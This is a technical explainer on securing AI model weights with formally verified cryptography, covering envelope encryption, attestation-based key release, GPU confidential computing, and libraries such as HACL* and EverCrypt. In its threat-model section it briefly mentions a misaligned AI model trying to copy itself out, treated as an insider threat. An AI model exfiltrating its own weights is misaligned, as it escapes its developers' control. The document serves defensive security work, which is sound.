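# Formally verified cryptography for protecting stored and transmitted AI model weights

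## How do encrypted model weights reach a GPU?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they account for most of its capability. Developers who want to keep them secret can encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, and release the decryption key only to machines that prove what software they run. Formally verified cryptography is encryption code with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Identifying the code that touches the key or the weights is the first step in working out how much of the route from an encrypted file to a running model developers could build from verified code.

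Encrypting model weights is meant to prevent theft, a risk that the US research organisation RAND described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million. Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training, and needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware to run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The route has six steps:

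1. Storage encryption: the developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in cloud storage.
2. Key unwrapping: a key-management service recovers the key that decrypts the file.
3. Network connection: the machine that will run the model contacts that service over an encrypted channel.
4. Attestation check: before releasing the key, the service examines hardware-signed evidence of what the machine is running.
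5. Loader: a program on the machine decrypts the file in protected memory.
6. CPU-to-GPU transfer: the main processor encrypts the weights again for the GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, and the GPU decrypts them into its own memory.

The step numbers label pieces of code and don't exactly match the order in which they run. Steps 3 and 4 must succeed before the service does the unwrapping in step 2.

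### The encrypted file and its two keys

In step 1, a developer storing a one-terabyte file of weights in a cloud bucket will probably have encrypted it with AES-GCM, the usual choice for authenticated encryption, which hides the data and also detects any change to the ciphertext. AES-GCM takes a key, a nonce and the plaintext, and returns the ciphertext with a short tag. On decryption, the code recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. Without this check, an attacker who controlled the bucket could alter the weights even without being able to read them.

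A nonce is a value that must never repeat under one key. AES-GCM uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (written ⊕), so that C = P ⊕ S. Two pieces of plaintext that share a key and a nonce also share S, and anyone who holds both ciphertexts can compute

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

without any key. A repeat also helps the attacker recover a secret value behind the tags and then forge them. The algorithm itself does nothing to prevent repeats; the code that calls it has to.

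Large files make nonces harder to manage. One AES-GCM call can encrypt about 64 GiB, so a terabyte needs at least 15 calls, each with a different nonce, and far more if the program works in smaller chunks. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that weights are so large that a developer may exceed a cipher's safe usage limits sooner than with ordinary data. This is especially likely when one key covers many models or the developer repeatedly re-encrypts the same weights.

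The data key encrypts the weights file, so it can't be stored unencrypted beside that file. In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, and stores the result with the weights. Protecting a terabyte of weights then depends on controlling who can decrypt a few dozen bytes.

A key-management service (KMS) holds the wrapping key, never releases it, and uses it only for callers that its policy allows. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, decryption then depends on being authorised by a policy rather than on knowing a key. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted file and its wrapping key, and gains access with one edit to the policy. The security of the weights therefore depends heavily on who runs the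 KMS and where it is located.

### Where the plaintext can exist

A model produces its output by repeatedly multiplying its inputs by its weights, and the hardware needs the unencrypted weights to do that. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on ciphertext, would in principle remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it had not matured enough for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model on new inputs). The developer therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere and can only choose where.

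The usual choice is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside it. A whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine; AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the mechanism as memory encryption. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and an AES engine inside the processor's memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. The design treats the hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines), the administrators and the attached devices as potentially hostile.

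A remote key management service (KMS) needs attestation to distinguish a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) from an attacker's laptop requesting a key. The platform computes hashes of the firmware, operating system and programs it starts, and the hardware signs those hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer or cloud provider. The result is an attestation report. The recipient checks its signature and compares the hashes with a list of software it has approved.

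### How the key is released

Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine these parts into a sequence of four moves, which covers steps 2 to 4 of the route.

At the start, the KMS holds the wrapping key and the TEE holds nothing secret. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so programs on the untrusted host relay its traffic. It opens a secure channel to the KMS through these programs, typically with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic.

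Next, the TEE generates a new key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the attestation report, so that the hardware's signature covers both the software hashes and the public key. The TEE then sends the KMS this report and the encrypted data key stored with the weights.

If the KMS finds that the report's signature is valid and the software is on the approved list, it unwraps the data key, re-encrypts it to the public key in the report, and sends it back. Only the TEE that made the key pair can decrypt it.

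The signed report includes the public key so that the host, which relays every message, cannot substitute its own. If the key were sent separately, the host could forward a genuine report from a genuine TEE with its own public key attached, and the KMS would encrypt the data key in a form the host could decrypt. Including the public key also makes old reports much less useful to a thief, because the reply to a replayed report can be read only with the private key, which never left the original TEE.

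The version in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds an explicit guard against replay. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random challenge, which the machine must include in the evidence it returns. (NVIDIA calls this value a nonce too, but it isn't used to encrypt the weights.) The evidence covers the GPU, the CPU and the guest software. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU states. A separate key broker releases the key only after the verifier has accepted all the evidence.

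Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a coding error makes the KMS validate the signature incorrectly, an attacker can replace the TEE's software with a malicious version and still pass the check. Even a correct check can fail if the list of approved software is out of date, because an attacker can start a retired TEE image with a known flaw, obtain the key through the normal process, and then exploit the flaw from outside.

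If the TLS session is broken, an eavesdropper still sees only ciphertext because the data key is encrypted to the TEE's public key. But an attacker who can impersonate the KMS could send a data key of their own choosing and have the TEE load a file they prepared. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a leading TLS implementation, over the nine years in which the project had graded severity.

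### From the loader to GPU memory

In step 5, once the TEE has the data key, the loader fetches the encrypted file through the host, checks the tags, and decrypts the weights into protected memory. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the loader contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained its image could extract them. It is also generic, so the same program can serve many models without frequent changes. That makes it a more promising candidate for a proof than most software in an AI company, which changes every day.

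The loader is also badly exposed, because every byte it reads comes through a host that the attacker may control. A bug in how it parses that data could let the attacker run code inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights. The same risk applies to the TLS client, the KMS client and any other code in the TEE that reads messages from outside. Any program that can decrypt the weights can also leak them, so the developer must make sure that the loader uses them only to run the model.

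Step 6 is needed because the GPU is a separate device. NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations all support confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, but the GPU also needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The driver software in that virtual machine encrypts the weights a second time, under session keys shared with the GPU. In the Blackwell setup that NVIDIA describes in its release notes, the ciphertext then passes through a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory between the virtual machine and the device. The GPU reads the ciphertext from the buffer and decrypts it into private memory, ready for use.

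The weights have now gone through authenticated encryption twice, with different keys and different code, and were in the CPU's memory as plaintext in between. The KMS could conceivably shorten this route by checking the GPU's own attestation report and releasing the data key directly to the GPU, so that the CPU only forwards ciphertext it cannot read. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for an encrypted path of this kind, with decryption only inside the accelerator, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems. They also note that Blackwell still depends on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code verification. For now, then, anyone hoping to verify the route has to account for the software on the CPU side.

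### Who the attacker is

Confidential computing assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host machine, the network and the storage bucket that holds the encrypted weights. This assumption doesn't specify the attacker's skill or funding, which are commonly graded using RAND's scale of five security levels.

RAND defines each security level by the attacks it should withstand. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which include many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking teams. The strongest of these institutions can mount more than 100 such operations a year. A system at SL5 should withstand the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and its experts disagreed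 about whether any system could seriously hinder such an attacker.

RAND asks for confidential computing from SL4 upwards, using a TEE that resists physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and stay there, which is stricter than letting an outside KMS deliver it. The TEE may run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. At SL5, RAND also asks for formal verification of the hardware components that are critical to the security of the weights.

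The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues describes an SL5 attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of published research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access built up over decades. Such an attacker can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, break into the building, exploit the network, or use side channels (clues such as timing or electrical emissions that indirectly reveal a secret). The draft classifies a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat.

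Correct cryptographic code is necessary against an opponent like that, but far from sufficient. The most obvious gap is physical attack. The weights must be in plaintext while the chip computes, so the compute cores are themselves a target, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

### What a commercial design leaves out

NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models is designed to let a company run another firm's model on its own premises without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The model provider supplies an encrypted virtual machine image and encrypted weights. The customer's staff launch the image on approved hardware, and the key arrives only after attestation succeeds. In one validated setup from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, products from the security vendor Fortanix handle the attestation policy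 and key release.

The protections are real. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, an administrator of the host should be unable to read the virtual machine's memory, and an attacker who copies the disk should get only ciphertext. The same document is candid about the exclusions. The architecture does not protect against:

- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine
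- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels and physical attack
- denial of service, since the operator can always pull the plug.

The exclusion of vulnerable inference code covers a lot of software. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access plaintext weights to run inside the attested boundary. In the configuration from NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, those components are an Ubuntu operating system with its Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver, an attestation client and an inference server. They all belong to the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Attestation won't expose a bug in any of them, because it confirms only that the approved software is running. Approved software with an undiscovered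 flaw still produces the hashes that the KMS accepts.

Proofs about code can help with part of this list by ruling out whole classes of programming error and certain timing side channels. No proof about a program can protect against a bribed administrator or a probe on a circuit board.

The case for proofs is still strong for the code that handles keys, because there is relatively little of it and one mistake can expose the key to everything else. AI now finds such mistakes in bulk. Monthly figures from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to about 109,300 published software vulnerabilities in 2026 by 5 December, against about 47,800 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the flood to AI-driven searching. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, but a key's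 owner can't rely on that average when a state might spend a billion dollars to obtain the key.

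## What does a proof about cryptographic code establish?

Calling a library "formally verified" doesn't specify which properties its developers proved. Code that handles a data key can leak it if any of four properties is missing: memory safety, functional correctness, secret independence, and the security of the algorithm or protocol itself.

### The four properties

A memory-safe program never reads or writes outside the bounds of its buffers and never uses memory it has already released. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, disclosed in 2014, broke this rule and let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys, by sending a malformed request. A memory-safety proof rules out this class of bug, but a function that stays inside its buffers can still compute the wrong answer.

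Functional correctness means that for every input, the code returns the result the specification gives. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, gives a missed carry as a typical violation. Cryptographic code splits numbers too long for one processor register into pieces, and a programmer can forget to carry between pieces in a rare case that random tests never hit. In *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues mention an arithmetic bug in OpenSSL that allowed full key recovery, and a speed-up to OpenSSL's AES-GCM code that nearly shipped even though it let attackers forge arbitrary messages. If a loader had used that AES-GCM code, an attacker could have forged a weights file that passed the tag check. But functional correctness concerns only inputs and outputs, so correct code can still leak a secret through its timing.

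Secret independence means that the code's branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. It is hard to achieve by hand. Barbosa and colleagues recount that a botched patch for a timing flaw in TLS led to a new flaw in OpenSSL, Lucky 13, and that the patch for Lucky 13 led to yet another. A proof of secret independence rules out leaks through branches and memory addresses, but very little else. For example, an encryption function that simply copied its input to its output would still be secret independent.

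Security of the algorithm or protocol is a property of the design, and cryptographers can prove it before anyone has written any code. They work in two styles. In the symbolic style, messages and keys are indivisible symbols, and the attacker can combine them only by listed rules such as

Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m,

which means that decrypting with the right key recovers the message. This suits an automatic search for logical flaws, such as a key-release protocol that lets the host substitute its own public key.

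In the computational style, keys and messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker that runs for at most time t succeeds with probability at most ε. The usual proof shows how to turn a successful attacker into a program that solves a problem mathematicians believe is hard. Neither style of proof rules out a missed carry or a buffer overrun in the code that implements the scheme.

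### A worked example: comparing two tags

The loader compares the 16-byte tags t, which it recomputes during decryption, and r, which is stored with the file. The attacker may control the storage, so r is public. The tag t has to stay secret, because an attacker who learned the right tag for an altered ciphertext could attach it and pass the check.

The specification is short: equal(t, r) is 1 if t[i] = r[i] for every i from 0 to 15, and 0 otherwise. It comes with a precondition, that both buffers hold at least 16 bytes. The obvious program stops at the first difference:

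```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if t[i] != r[i]: return 0
return 1
```

This tag check is functionally correct. If it returns 0, it has found two bytes that differ, and if it reaches the end, all 16 pairs match. Given the precondition, it's also memory-safe. But its running time grows with the number of leading bytes that match. An attacker who can time it precisely could choose an altered ciphertext, keep it unchanged while trying all 256 values of the first tag byte, keep the value for which the check takes slightly longer, and move on to the next byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible tags for blind guessing. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times, but the total would still be far smaller than 2¹²⁸.

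The standard repair looks at every byte regardless:

```
d = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    d = d OR (t[i] XOR r[i])
return (d == 0)
```

The XOR of two bytes is zero only if they are equal, and the OR preserves any difference, so d ends at zero exactly when the tags match. Both programs meet the same specification, so a functional-correctness proof gives no reason to prefer the safe one.

A proof of secret independence separates them. It starts from a leakage model, a formal statement of what an attacker can observe. In the most common model the attacker sees every branch the program takes and every memory address it touches. Write L(t, r) for that record. The code is secret-independent if

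L(t, r) = L(t′, r) for every r and every pair of secret tags t and t′.

Suppose r is all zeros, t starts with the byte 1, and t′ starts with 0 followed by 1. Both programs reject both tags. The early-exit version makes one pass through its loop for t and two for t′, so the records differ and no proof can succeed. The repaired version makes 16 passes over the same addresses whatever the tags contain.

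The loader must then branch on the answer, which depends on t. This is harmless because the attacker finds out anyway whether the file was accepted. The definition can allow for it by requiring equal records only when t and t′ give the same answer, which Barbosa and colleagues call support for public outputs. A checker without this support would reject good decryption code.

The usual name for this guarantee, constant-time, is too strong. The guarantee covers the program's logical steps, but the actual running time can still vary with public data, such as the length of a file. Some processors also take longer to divide certain numbers, which only a more detailed leakage model captures. The common model excludes power consumption, radio emissions, and attacks such as Spectre, which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively. A compiler can also turn branch-free source code into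 code that branches.

Many developers look for timing leaks with automatic detectors, without attempting a proof. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (2023), these detectors can miss real leaks, mainly because of vector instructions, indirect flows of information, and secrets generated inside the program. When a detector finds no leaks, that is useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

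### How people obtain the proofs

With an interactive prover such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL Light, a person writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The method can handle difficult mathematics and inputs of any length, but it takes a lot of skilled work.

F*, Dafny and Verus move much of that work to a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and a checker turns them into formulas for the solver. F* and Dafny are separate languages, and a translator turns their code into C or another common language. Verus checks annotated Rust.

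SAW, a tool from the company Galois, works on existing programs. It runs the compiled code on symbols in place of numbers, which yields a formula for each output, and then uses a solver to compare that formula with a specification in a language called Cryptol. Boston, Breese and colleagues, in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, applied it to AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 in AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. The SHA-384 specification includes this function of a 64-bit word x, where ⋙ rotates the bits to the right:

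S(x) = (x ⋙ 28) ⊕ (x ⋙ 34) ⊕ (x ⋙ 39)

The fast assembly code contains none of those rotations except the 28. It rotates x by 5, combines the result with x by exclusive-or, rotates by 6, combines with x again, and rotates by 28. Following the symbol x through these steps gives

x ⋙ 5
→ (x ⋙ 5) ⊕ x
→ (x ⋙ 11) ⊕ (x ⋙ 6) ⊕ x
→ (x ⋙ 39) ⊕ (x ⋙ 34) ⊕ (x ⋙ 28),

which is S(x) for all 2⁶⁴ values of x at once. Buried in the full algorithm, this equivalence was too hard for the solver to find, so the engineers stated it as a separate rule, which the solver then confirmed.

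CBMC is a bounded model checker for C. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, combines the program and the desired property into one formula, and has a solver search for an input that breaks the property. A bound of 16 passes covers the entire tag comparison, but only a tiny part of a loader's loop over a terabyte, unless the developer isolates the work on each chunk in a function small enough to check.

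| Approach | What the result covers | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive provers (Rocq, HOL Light) | Inputs of any size | The kernel; the model of the programming language or processor; a compiler, unless the proof is about machine code |
| Solver-backed languages (F*, Dafny, Verus) | Inputs of any size | The language's checker; its solver, usually Z3; any translator; the compiler |
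| Symbolic execution (SAW) | The input sizes that the engineers chose | SAW and its models of compiled code; its solvers; the last stage of compilation for C |
| Bounded model checking (CBMC) | Runs up to the chosen bound | CBMC and its model of C; its solver; the compiler |

Using SAW requires extra trust but makes proofs shorter. Boston and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 lines of proof for AES-256-GCM. They estimate that EverCrypt, a library verified in F*, used about 2,000 lines of supporting proof for AES-GCM, plus more mixed into the code. The EverCrypt proofs, however, cover inputs of any size.

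A single project often needs several of these tools. For s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of TLS, engineers use SAW for functional correctness, CBMC for memory safety and SideTrail for timing (Chapman, Petcher and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS*, 2024).

### What every proof assumes

Whichever tool produced it, a proof about code holds in practice only under four assumptions:

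- The specification describes the right behaviour.
- The proof tool is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof.
- The compiler and processor behave as the proof's model of them predicts.
- Every caller obeys the preconditions.

Boston and colleagues think the specification carries the highest risk of accidental error. Suppose the tag specification compared only the first n bytes, with n read from the file. A program could meet that specification, and an attacker who set n to zero would pass the check with any tag. No tool can catch this, because the code meets its specification. People have to read the specification, which is shorter than the proof. For the two AWS-LC algorithms, the specification is about 600 lines, and the proof script, which the tool checks, is 1,286 lines. Even then, a specification written to suit a code proof may differ from the description that cryptographers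 analysed for security. *Cryptographic validation beyond implementation correctness*, a workshop proposal, calls for independently checkable evidence that links the two.

Flaws in proof tools are less likely to produce a false proof by accident. A bug in SAW's model of a processor instruction would usually make a proof fail, because any small error completely changes cryptographic outputs. But most tools have bugs that would let someone deliberately construct a false proof that looks sound, and Boston and colleagues conclude that trusting verified code means trusting the team that verified it. An AI developer who expects infiltration by a state should probably rerun the proofs and have its own staff review the specifications.

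A proof about assembly or machine code relies less on assumptions about the compiler, since little or no compilation remains. It still assumes that the processor behaves as modeled. Engineers build processor models from manufacturers' manuals, which contain errors.

A verified function protects the weights only if the code that calls it uses it correctly. AES-GCM requires a new nonce for each encryption under the same key, and if the program that encrypts the weights reuses one, a verified routine leaks as much as an unverified one. A loader that ignores the result of the tag check can accept altered weights even if the comparison has been proved correct. This matters in practice because, over the past decade, Bhargavan has repeatedly seen bugs in unverified wrappers and interface code while large verified components stayed free of them.

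### Correct code for a broken algorithm

A functional-correctness proof shows that code computes the specified algorithm exactly, even if that algorithm is weak. An attack that works on the specification therefore works on every correct implementation. Even a computational security proof gives no protection if the problem it assumes is hard turns out to be easy.

This possibility became much less remote on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so checking code against its specification could not have revealed them. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They urged a faster move to post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because the findings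 do not affect those standards.

Those standards replace public-key algorithms. If the weakness is in those algorithms, the exposed parts of the route to the GPU would be the ones that use public keys: the TLS handshake, the signatures on attestation reports, and the encryption of the data key to the TEE. AES-GCM, which protects the weights file itself, is not a public-key algorithm. Developers who replace an algorithm will need new code and new proofs, because a proof about X25519 doesn't apply to its replacement.

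### Proof and FIPS 140-3 validation

Buyers of cryptographic software will see the word "validated" more often than "verified", and it usually refers to FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out this standard, which has four levels of security across eleven areas. An accredited laboratory tests a module against the requirements, then a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results and issues a certificate. According to Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026), certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to historical status on 21 September 2026.

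Validation relies on known-answer tests, not proof. The laboratory feeds the module chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The tag comparison alone has 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs of tags, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the early-exit version would pass every test. NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Protzenko and Spitters (2024), in *Modernizing FIPS for safe languages and verified libraries*, point to the long history of bugs in every major certified library.

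The certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module, which appears in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), is at Level 1. It marks non-invasive security, the area that deals with side channels, as not applicable, and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside, such as a data key from a KMS. NIST explains in its guidance that validation also gives no assurance that a product uses its module correctly, so the assumption about callers remains.

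Laboratories run the compiled module on real processors and operating systems, which can expose compiler faults. A proof about source code misses these faults because it assumes the compiler is correct. But the laboratories' work is slow. The certificate for OpenSSL 3.5's FIPS module came about 19 months after OpenSSL 3.5 was released in April 2025, according to Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*. The AWS-LC proofs took six months to write, but a computer can rerun them in about half an hour after each change to the code.

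A US federal agency cannot substitute proof for validation, because NIST treats data under unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext, however thoroughly someone has verified the code. Protzenko and Spitters want reviewers to examine the specifications and final theorems of verified libraries instead of the generated code. In July 2024, NIST held a workshop on letting machine-checkable proofs satisfy some requirements that now call for tests. Chapman and colleagues asked what incentive laboratories would have for accepting such evidence. For now, a developer can look for a library that has both validation and proofs, such as AWS-LC, which holds a Level 1 certificate and for which Amazon has proofs covering some of the library's most widely used algorithms.

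## What do HACL* and EverCrypt prove, and where do they run?

HACL* is a library of verified primitives in C. EverCrypt combines it with verified assembly code behind a single interface. Both came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 and ran with Carnegie Mellon University and the French research institute Inria. The project aimed to replace the software behind secure web traffic with verified code. For protecting model weights, the libraries mainly provide authenticated encryption, hashing and key exchange.

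### From specification to C

HACL* is written in Low*, a subset of the F* language. A Low* file contains executable code and its preconditions, postconditions and proof steps. The executable code can use only features that C offers, such as fixed-size integers, arrays and manually managed memory. F* checks the file using the Z3 solver and then discards the proofs, and the KaRaMeL translator turns the remaining code into C.

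Multiplication in Curve25519, the elliptic curve behind the X25519 key exchange, is a good example to follow through. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The specification from Protzenko, Parno and colleagues (2020), in *EverCrypt*, is a single line of F*:

```
let mul (e0:elem) (e1:elem) = (e0 * e1) % prime
```

A processor can't run this directly, because the numbers have up to 255 bits and an ordinary register holds 64. The portable C version therefore splits each number into five pieces of 51 bits:

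a = a₀ + a₁·2⁵¹ + a₂·2¹⁰² + a₃·2¹⁵³ + a₄·2²⁰⁴

Multiplying a by b takes 25 small products. Some of them have a weight of 2²⁵⁵ or more, and these wrap around with a factor of 19, because 2²⁵⁵ leaves the remainder 19 when divided by p. The lowest piece of the result starts out as

c₀ = a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

If every piece is below 2⁵¹, then c₀ is below 77 × 2¹⁰², which fits in 109 bits, so the code can add the products in 128-bit integers and carry later. Programmers working by hand sometimes miss carries here. In Low*, they have to prove that each piece stays small enough.

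The Low* function's precondition requires that its three arrays are still allocated and that the two inputs are either the same array or don't overlap. Its postcondition guarantees that the function has changed only the output array and that the number stored there equals `mul` of the two inputs. The C code contains neither condition and is an ordinary function on arrays of 64-bit integers.

HACL* enforces secret independence through types. A secret integer has a type that does not allow comparison, division or use as an array index, as Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Project Everest* (2026), a retrospective by the project's members. The early-exit tag comparison would fail this check because it branches on a secret byte. The proof that these types are sufficient is on paper and extends only as far as the C code.

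### Assembly code in Vale

C was too slow for some uses. The primitives in HACL* (Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2017) matched the fastest C code in OpenSSL but ran 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the best hand-written assembly. The project therefore also developed Vale, a language for writing assembly code with preconditions and postconditions.

Vale translates the annotated assembly into F*, which checks it against a model of the processor's instructions. Users have to trust the processor model and the small program that prints the final instructions, but not Vale itself, because an error in Vale makes a proof fail. The team also wrote a checker that tracks secrets through the code to verify secret independence, and proved the checker correct.

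AES-GCM was the hardest part. The team's first verified version was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's, so they ported OpenSSL's code to Vale. That code processes six 16-byte blocks at a time and runs encryption twelve blocks ahead of authentication to keep the processor busy. One team member was convinced for two days that the code was wrong in a corner case, then worked out why it was correct and proved it.

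### What users of the toolchain have to trust

KaRaMeL is unverified. Its developers proved on paper that a small core of the translation is correct, but the tool has since grown well beyond that core. Ahman and colleagues count six bugs that got past both the paper proof and the tool's internal checks. In one, the 8-bit expression (255 + 1) / 2 is 0 in Low*, because the sum wraps around to zero, but 128 in C, which widens the numbers before adding them. Another was in a hand-written function that, like the repaired tag check, compares values without branching. The team rewrote that function in Low* and proved it correct.

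F* has had 26 soundness bugs, any of which could in principle let it accept a false proof, and three were still open when the retrospective went to press. Most of the bugs appear only in programs that a typical user wouldn't write. F* also has no small kernel to recheck its proofs, so users have to trust all of F* and the Z3 solver.

### What EverCrypt adds

A program that calls HACL* directly must pick a function for a particular algorithm and processor type. With EverCrypt, it specifies the algorithm once, when it sets up the key, and later calls are the same whichever algorithm it chose. HACL*'s *Which API to use* says that switching algorithms usually means changing one argument. This is convenient if cryptographers find a weakness in the current algorithm.

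When the program starts, EverCrypt also checks which special instructions the processor has, then uses the fastest implementation of each algorithm that will run. The choice can't affect the results, because every implementation of an algorithm meets the same specification.

Calling assembly from C needs its own proof because Low* represents memory as typed arrays and passes arguments by name, while Vale represents memory as a flat sequence of bytes and takes arguments from particular registers, which differ between Windows and Linux. Protzenko and colleagues defined what such a call does in 17 lines of F*, supported by 1,595 lines of definitions that users have to trust. They proved that 31 calls from C into assembly preserve the guarantees on both sides. The proof doesn't cover a few hand-written macros that identify the target processor type for the compiler.

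In 2020, EverCrypt and the applications built on it totaled about 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, which produced about 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly. The work took three person-years, plus about one more for infrastructure and testing. The combined code base has grown since then, and in February 2026 Bhargavan put it at 245,000 lines of source and 135,000 lines of output.

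EverCrypt is fast enough to protect model weights. On a 3.6 GHz Intel desktop processor, its AES-GCM took less than one clock cycle per byte for larger messages, matching or beating OpenSSL. At that rate, a single core could decrypt a terabyte in under five minutes if the storage could keep up. EverCrypt's Curve25519 took 113,614 cycles per operation, compared with 118,604 for OpenSSL and 115,122 for the fastest unverified implementation. Engineers had earlier found several arithmetic bugs in that fastest implementation by comparing its outputs with those of verified libraries.

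EverCrypt includes no security proofs for the algorithms themselves.

### Which processors have verified AES-GCM?

EverCrypt's verified AES-GCM runs only on x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's and AMD's server chips. *Algorithms*, a support table from Cryspen, which helps maintain HACL*, lists it as "x86 only". An older copy of the source code on Rust Digger shows that the processor must have the AES-NI, PCLMULQDQ, AVX, SSE and MOVBE features. If any is missing, EverCrypt returns an error without encrypting the data.

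Ahman and colleagues describe a fallback to portable C in this situation, but their list of HACL* algorithms doesn't include AES, and the source code has no such fallback. The team once verified AES-GCM in C, but it ran 3,670 times slower than their first assembly version, which reached 990 megabytes per second. Decrypting a terabyte with the C version would take about six weeks.

The limitation does little harm on the usual route to the GPU, because AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines have the necessary instructions. A developer with Arm servers has to choose something else:

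- ChaCha20-Poly1305 is another form of authenticated encryption, and HACL* has verified C code for it that runs on any processor. It is slower than AES-GCM on chips with AES instructions, but a developer who controls both the program that encrypts the weights and the loader is free to use it.
- An unverified AES library would keep the file format unchanged. An old release of Docs.rs' *Evercrypt & HACL Rust bindings* had a build option that did this, substituting a separate AES implementation on processors that EverCrypt didn't support. The option is easy to overlook, and a program built with it could appear to use verified AES when it doesn't.

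Cryspen's own Rust library, libcrux, which reuses HACL* code, takes the safer course and reports that the hardware is unsupported.

Even on the right processor, the calling program must split large files and find a source of randomness. In the header file that Rust Digger hosts, EverCrypt's encryption function takes the message length as a 32-bit number, which limits each call to just under 4 GiB. A terabyte of weights therefore needs at least 233 calls, each with its own nonce, while AES-GCM's own limit would require only 15. The 2020 version of EverCrypt had no function for obtaining random data. HACL* includes a generator that expands a random seed, but the seed must come from the operating system or the hardware. If that source is weak, the data key is weak too, even with a sound proof of AES-GCM.

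### Where the code runs

Outside users have mostly adopted single algorithms. HACL*'s developers made this easy by arranging the code so that a project can copy a handful of C files into its own source tree. The main deployments are:

- Firefox: in September 2017, Mozilla announced that it would ship HACL*'s Curve25519 in Firefox 57 that November. The new code performed 19,500 operations per second, against 15,100 for the code it replaced. According to Ahman and colleagues, around 17 algorithms in NSS, Firefox's cryptographic library, now come from HACL* as C code. NSS also includes the Vale assembly for Curve25519.
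- WireGuard and the Linux kernel: Jason Donenfeld, who created the WireGuard virtual private network, used EverCrypt's Curve25519 in the kernel's version of WireGuard. Microsoft Research's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* named WireGuard as a user when EverCrypt launched in 2019. The 2026 retrospective lists both WireGuard and the kernel as current users.
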